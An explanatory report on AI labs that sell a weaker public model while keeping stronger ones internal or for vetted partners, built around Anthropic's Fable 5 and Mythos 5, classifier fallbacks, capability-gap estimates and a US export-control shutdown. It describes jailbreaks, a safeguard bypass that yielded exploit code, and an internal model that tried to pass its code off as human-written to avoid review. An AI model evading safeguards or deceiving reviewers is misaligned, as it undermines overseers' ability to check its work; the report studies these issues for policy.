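# Overseeing AI labs whose public model is not their strongest

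## What does it mean to sell one model and hold back a stronger one?

Some AI companies sell the public one version of a model and keep a stronger or less guarded version for themselves or a small group of vetted customers. In the clearest case, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, released one new model under two names on the same day in June 2026: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a few organisations that defend important computer systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI, fearing misuse, at first published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, then released the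 larger ones in steps over the rest of the year.

A government overseeing such a company will start with the product on sale, because its staff can buy and test it. How much they miss depends on how the company has split its models. Sometimes the two versions differ only in their safeguards. Sometimes they are different models, and only vetted partners get the stronger one. Sometimes nobody outside the company can use the stronger model. Anthropic went through all three arrangements in the first half of 2026.

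### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Setting those numbers, which is called training, is slow and expensive. Running the model afterwards means loading the file onto suitable computers and sending it requests. Anyone with a copy can do this, and can leave out any protections the developer put around the model. So Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models and sell access instead. Customers type into an app, or send requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), and get an answer back. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the full model and remove its safeguards, so there is no longer a difference between the developer's version and the public's to regulate.

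Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the end of June about Fable's return to the market, describes the company's own. Some are built into the weights, because the company trains the model to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model. The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block the ones that look dangerous. The company also reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and it keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days for that purpose, according to the launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company can switch off the safeguards outside the model for one customer and leave them on for everyone else without changing the weights, which makes it possible to sell the same model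 under two names.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. A model's full capability is what it can do when its safeguards are off and skilled people are drawing out its best work. Its reachable capability is what a determined user can still get out of the public version, which anyone can use or buy and which has all its safeguards on. Good safeguards keep reachable capability far below full capability in dangerous subjects, and a universal jailbreak removes most of that gap.

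### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the long technical document a lab usually publishes with a new model, describes them as two configurations of the same underlying weights. Anthropic says it used two names because the safeguards differ. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is a restricted version, meaning that the company serves it only to vetted outside users. The first of these were the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that maintain critical software, and Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. One set of weights can therefore appear in more than two forms, so a regulator has to ask which safeguards are off for which users.

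Suppose a programmer using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to search her company's code for security holes. Anthropic's help page says classifiers check her message along with memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, so a file can trigger a block when the question alone would not. Her request is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both look for security holes, and Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

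The classifier flags her request, so Fable does not answer it. Instead, the system runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in the same conversation. This hand-over is called the fallback. According to the June wording of the help page, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, she sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The code review she gets may well be useful, but it comes from Opus 4.8. Software developers who reach Fable through the API get back a refusal that names the classifier responsible, and the request goes to another model only if they have set that up, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

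Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. The under-5% figure comes from the company's own early data and averages over all users. Someone who uses Claude to draft contracts might never see fallbacks, but a biologist at launch would have seen them constantly, because Fable handed over most requests in biology and chemistry. Since then, a classifier added at the end of June has flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, while an August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

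At first, the notice did not cover requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing the infrastructure for large training runs. For these, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made its answers worse without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, described AI researchers' angry reaction. Anthropic apologised and, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog, moved those requests to the same visible fallback as the others. The company revised its system card to match on 11 June, two days after launch. Until the change took effect, an outside tester working in that field could have measured a deliberately weakened model without seeing any sign of it in the answers.

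A government inspector in the programmer's place would buy a Fable 5 subscription, set it some hacking tasks and get roughly the scores of Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 would be answering. Anthropic reports the same result in its system card. In another of its tests, with the fallback turned off so that blocked requests got no answer, Fable made no progress on such tasks, but the testers did not try to get round the safeguards. I see no reason to doubt either result, but they mostly measure the classifiers. Anthropic rates the model behind those classifiers far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, the programs that use a flaw in software to break into a system. The inspector would miss a fault in the safeguards, and would not learn how much of that ability the fault would let users reach.

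It is unclear how likely such a fault is. Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Three days after the launch, the US government put both versions under export controls after learning of a much narrower bypass, and Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July.

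### A stronger model that only partners can use

Two months earlier, Anthropic had sold one model and held back a different one. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its next-best model at the time was Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

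Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a few weeks of use, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic made the decision at its own discretion. In a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company explains that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules under which it assesses the risks of its models.

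Jailbreaks matter less on the public side of this arrangement, because Opus 4.6 ran on different weights from Mythos Preview and no jailbreak of it could expose the stronger model. But an inspector could test Opus 4.6 flawlessly, with its safeguards off and expert testers, and still learn nothing about the organisations using Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to the original 50 or so. By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and a list of such flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Anthropic requires new members to meet its security requirements before they get access, but testing the public model cannot show whether those requirements are good enough or whether members keep to them.

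### A model that stays inside the company

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model to the public on 7 April. A model that a company uses only internally is an internal model, and internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, including building the next model. It is unclear how long Mythos Preview stayed strictly internal, because many partners had already been using it for several weeks by the announcement. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the magazine Fortune published a story about the model less than two weeks before the announcement. Internal use had begun about a month before that story.

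During such a period, a regulator who looks only at the public version won't know the stronger model exists, because that model has no product page and no customers to complain about it. It can also cause harm without any outside users. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own systems that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, but the company reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions, and that it found some problems in its own safety processes only after it had begun using the model. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher includes a case in which the model tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review.

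Companies also keep variants they never mean to sell. Anthropic mentions a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview that existed during training, had no safeguards, and was used for some of the company's risk tests. So even when a company's best model is on sale to the public, a less guarded copy may exist in house. Any restricted version or internal model that can do more than the public version is a withheld model, however it was produced.

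### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

A lab can later release a model it first withheld. Anthropic took its Mythos line from internal use to general sale in under four months, and has since released two more pairs of models.

| Date in 2026 | Open to anyone | Open to vetted outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Opus models | No announced programme; staff start using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
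| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

Like the June pair, each newer pair is a single model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through standing verification programmes. In most Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

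Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of test scores with a column for the public model. In the cybersecurity rows of that column, Anthropic prints the results of Mythos 5.2 instead, such as 76.3% on CyScenarioBench. A small label identifies Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic is not hiding the substitution, but a hurried reader could easily mistake these scores for the public model's. A customer who gives Fable 5.2 the same tasks should expect many of the answers to come from Opus 4.8.

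## How far ahead of the public model is the withheld one?

From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points higher than its best public one on the index the company uses to track its own progress. Gaining five points would have taken Anthropic about four months at its old pace, and takes about two at the pace it seems to be keeping now. Both time estimates are based on one company's scores and could easily be wrong by half. Outsiders cannot test an internal model, so any estimate has to start from what the developer chooses to share.

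### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it can rank models only for a while. Early models fail nearly all the tasks in a hard benchmark and later models pass nearly all of them, and in both cases the scores are too close together to rank the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, addresses this with its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

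The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In its usual form, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right, and a model far above it should get almost everything right. Statisticians fit all these numbers at once to the known results. Results from models tested on both an easy old benchmark and a hard new one place the two on the same scale, so the method can estimate a model's capability even if it wasn't tested on every benchmark.

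OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. It puts the company's internal benchmarks on the same scale as public ones, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's because the tests differ, but scores on the two indexes have risen at similar rates. Anthropic found that its models' AECI scores rose by 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

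### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the amount of computation used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR analysed scores that Anthropic supplied for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try those models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

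METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main benchmark result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

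METR also ran the fit with models from all developers and got 1.4. It suggested two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The index was only part of the case. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress in the comparison period was already fast by older standards. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a doubling since October 2025 would come on top of that near-doubling.

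METR's chart puts public and internal models on one timeline, with each internal model placed at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models don't fit an account that the public models alone would allow, in which Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who sees only released models therefore underestimates how fast the company is progressing as well as how far it has got.

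### A gap of about five points

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, used this chart to calculate the daily gap. The calculation starts in late February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, and ends in late September with an internal model that the chart labels Model 4. The average gap is about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if one counts the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market and the public had to use an older model. A different choice in the calculation lowers the average to 4.5.

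Anthropic's own figures from April are consistent with this. The company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend line and Opus 4.7, a public model it announced nine days later, 1.0 point above the same line. After allowing for nine days of growth in the trend, the gap between the two models was about 4.5 points. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the best public model before Opus 4.7, was roughly 8 points, judging by eye from Anthropic's chart. The gap varies a lot around its average because it jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when customers get one.

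Dividing a gap in points by the pace of progress converts it to time. At 15.5 points a year, Anthropic gained about 1.3 points a month, so a 5-point gap is about 3.9 months of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, it gains about 2.5 points a month, which puts customers only about 2.0 months behind, though the withheld model is still 5 points better than the public one.

The table instead holds the delay fixed, assuming that a lab always releases a model four months after its staff start using it. This is close to Anthropic's delay for the Mythos line. The table uses Anthropic's old pace, METR's main estimate, and the two ends of METR's wider range.

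| Pace, compared with before October 2025 | Points a year | Time to gain 5 points | Gap after a four-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 times | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 5.2 points |
| 1.1 times | 17.1 | 3.5 months | 5.7 points |
| 1.9 times | 29.5 | 2.0 months | 9.8 points |
| 2.9 times | 45.0 | 1.3 months | 15.0 points |

If METR's main estimate is right, a regulator who tracked only the length of the delay would find it unchanged at four months, even though the capability gap had nearly doubled.

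### Why these figures are rough

The table multiplies Anthropic's measurement of its old pace by METR's estimate of the change, and the two come from slightly different fits. A much bigger problem is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models already get nearly everything right. At that level, a large gain in capability barely raises the score, so the scores provide little information for fitting the withheld models. Public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from 20 November.

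The speed-up may also be partly an illusion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when Mythos was a single data point above the trend, suggested that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and then caught up. It also proposed a one-off increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models. The compute explanation now looks weaker, because METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and the newer unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The catching-up explanation remains possible, and METR lists a slow earlier stretch at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

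A five-point lead could mean much more in mathematics than in running a project. AECI tracks tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

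Brinton's calculation can also understate the gap. It counts Fable 5 as public capability once the model is on sale, despite the fallback, so in cybersecurity the gap between Anthropic's capabilities and its customers' is wider than the index suggests. The chart includes an internal model only once most employees can use it, so any earlier use by a smaller group makes the true delay longer.

### When the withheld model helps to build the next one

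METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's withheld model is helping the company advance further beyond its public model. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for that share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

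Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In Cotra's account, capability grows through more training compute and through better ideas, which get more out of the same compute. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. If compute still contributes one, ideas have to contribute three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speed-up of anywhere from two to three times.

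Finding ideas takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output requires a labour speed-up of roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra guesses that the required speed-up today is about ten times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about twelve times faster, but they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight.

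This calculation is very simple, and the figure of ten is uncertain. Still, outside researchers don't get the same help, because they have only the older model, with its fallback for requests about building frontier models. The lead has not yet produced AI that improves itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

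### What the unreleased models were doing in November

Brinton's average stops in September. The main account of what came after is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any the companies sold, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. Some staff wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

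Mathematical results are firmer evidence of the gap than the phrase "far more powerful", which doesn't measure it and comes from anonymous, mostly alarmed people. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

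These results show the minimum the withheld models can do, but not how far ahead of the public models they are. Measuring that would require giving the public version the same problem, expert help and computing budget. The budget may matter a great deal. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more compute on their models than ordinary users do. A regulator could therefore find that two versions perform similarly in an ordinary test and still miss most of the difference between what the company and its customers can achieve.

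In their replies to Axios, the companies did not dispute the gap. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

### Reasons to hold back and reasons to sell

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between public and withheld models to widen unless someone intervenes. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wants a rule that ties internal research use to public release. Patel bases the prediction on what the leading lab would lose by releasing a model, and one can accept it without supporting the rule.

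A release takes a lot of work that does nothing for the lab's own research. Staff have to build classifiers, user interfaces and secure arrangements with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. They also have to train the model for things customers want, such as slide decks and animated videos, which the lab's own researchers have little use for. All of this takes time away from the next model. Patel adds that the public or the government might turn on the company if each new release visibly replaces another group of workers, a risk the lab avoids by keeping the model internal.

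Meanwhile, the reward for releasing a model may shrink. If a lab believes it is close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), getting there first is worth more to it than a few extra months of sales. A lab also has good reason to withhold a model that it has not managed to make safe enough for the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial reason to release their strongest models, since they need enormous amounts of money for computers and a model that nobody outside can use brings in no subscriptions. But a lab can still earn money from a withheld model by charging vetted partners for access or, as some of the people Axios spoke to suggested, by selling products for business, science and mathematics that draw on the model without opening it to everyone.

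Competition for customers probably does more to narrow the gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is less than two months of progress at the public pace of 14 points a year, and in software engineering Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. With rivals this close, a lab that withheld its best model for four months could expect to lose customers.

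Anthropic has kept selling new Fable models, so its incentives in 2026 evidently still favoured selling. That could change quickly, because the pressure to sell depends on what rivals sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their best models, neither would lose customers to the other by doing so, and both would have more time for research.

### How soon rivals catch up

Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted about five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, or a little over six months from the day Anthropic's staff got the model. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that by 2 September, OpenAI was saying its unreleased Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

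The comparison is loose. OpenAI called Astra the first model to find and chain exploits in real-world software independently, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview unless OpenAI meant "independently" in a narrow sense. The comparison also relies on announcement dates, which companies choose. OpenAI said it had slowed development, so the match might otherwise have come sooner.

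OpenAI also limited its most advanced cyber capability to chosen partners, so even after a second lab had caught up, ordinary customers could not buy what either lab had. For a regulator worried about attackers, the more important date is when someone publishes weights with the same capability. The five-month gap between two companies that both keep their weights secret is a poor guide to that date.

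## What happened when the US government ordered both versions withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a list of American organisations, and Fable 5 followed on 1 July. That sequence is puzzling, because the government had acted on a fault in Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

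### Three days on the market

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming on 9 June and heard no objection. But the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, was already pressing for emergency export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, links that pressure to the growing list of partners with access to Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off the company's access once the government asked. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied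 any link to China.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 when its researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

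Accounts of 12 June differ. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and left the models up. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

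The order formally covered only foreign nationals, meaning people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, but it applied to them everywhere, including at Anthropic. Lutnick seems to have expected a full shutdown. Amodei called him that night after realising that the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

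Lutnick did not name Mythos Preview, and some organisations using that older model kept their access throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. But Techzine reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing and then learned that it could no longer have access. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while it was still testing them.

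### Treating access as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including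 China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the power in the act. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

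It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Its weights stay in the United States, and a user in Toronto sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of the technology. US law does treat some transfers inside the country as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law counts that as sending it to the foreigner's home country.

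Whether a chatbot's answer releases any technology is a separate question. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, and would have little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

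Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

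The outcome of this dispute determines which versions of a model the government can restrict under export law. If access to a model counts as an export, Commerce can restrict the public version, the restricted version and internal use by foreign staff, but not internal use by Americans. If only a transfer of the underlying technology counts, Commerce can do little about any version whose weights stay in the country, except keep foreign employees away from the weights themselves.

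Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. No ruling on Legion's argument or dismissal of the case appears to be public.

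### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

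The comparison with Opus 4.8 is especially informative because Opus 4.8 is Fable 5's fallback. If the classifiers had caught the Amazon researchers' requests, Opus 4.8 would have answered them, and it could find the same flaws. So this bypass added almost nothing to what people could already do through Fable 5.

The government was worried about more than those particular flaws. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, the danger is what Fable 5 could do for someone who got further past its safeguards, so it hardly matters that weaker models could do what Amazon got it to do. Amazon's researchers had found a gap in those safeguards within about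 two days of launch, after other testers had spent thousands of hours on them.

The two sides disagree about whether a small bypass is a sign that a large one is close. Anthropic has a good reason to think it isn't. The company says the bypass got only into Fable 5's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers also block. We should expect small bypasses of this kind in a system with such a wide margin, and finding one is little evidence of how well the system blocks harmful requests. Anthropic also pointed out, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, so recalling models on this basis would stop essentially all new releases.

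On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. The government has not published those tests. If its testers got much further than Amazon did, the order would look much more reasonable. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Even if the officials were right, the group could have learned the same things from Kimi.

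### The return of both models

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where officials from several agencies met with them almost daily. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove everything was already resolved. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, judged the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more.

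Lutnick released Mythos 5 while this work continued. The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

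| Date in June and July 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | On sale to anyone | Open to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Cleared for over 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Back for approved US organisations; other partners still waiting |

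Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of attempts. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%.) That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and it offers less protection than it suggests against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred attempts from one account ought to show up in its reviews of past use.

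The new classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Requests it flags, rightly or wrongly, go to Opus 4.8, which could find all the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifier therefore did little to keep those flaws from an attacker, while inconveniencing ordinary programmers.

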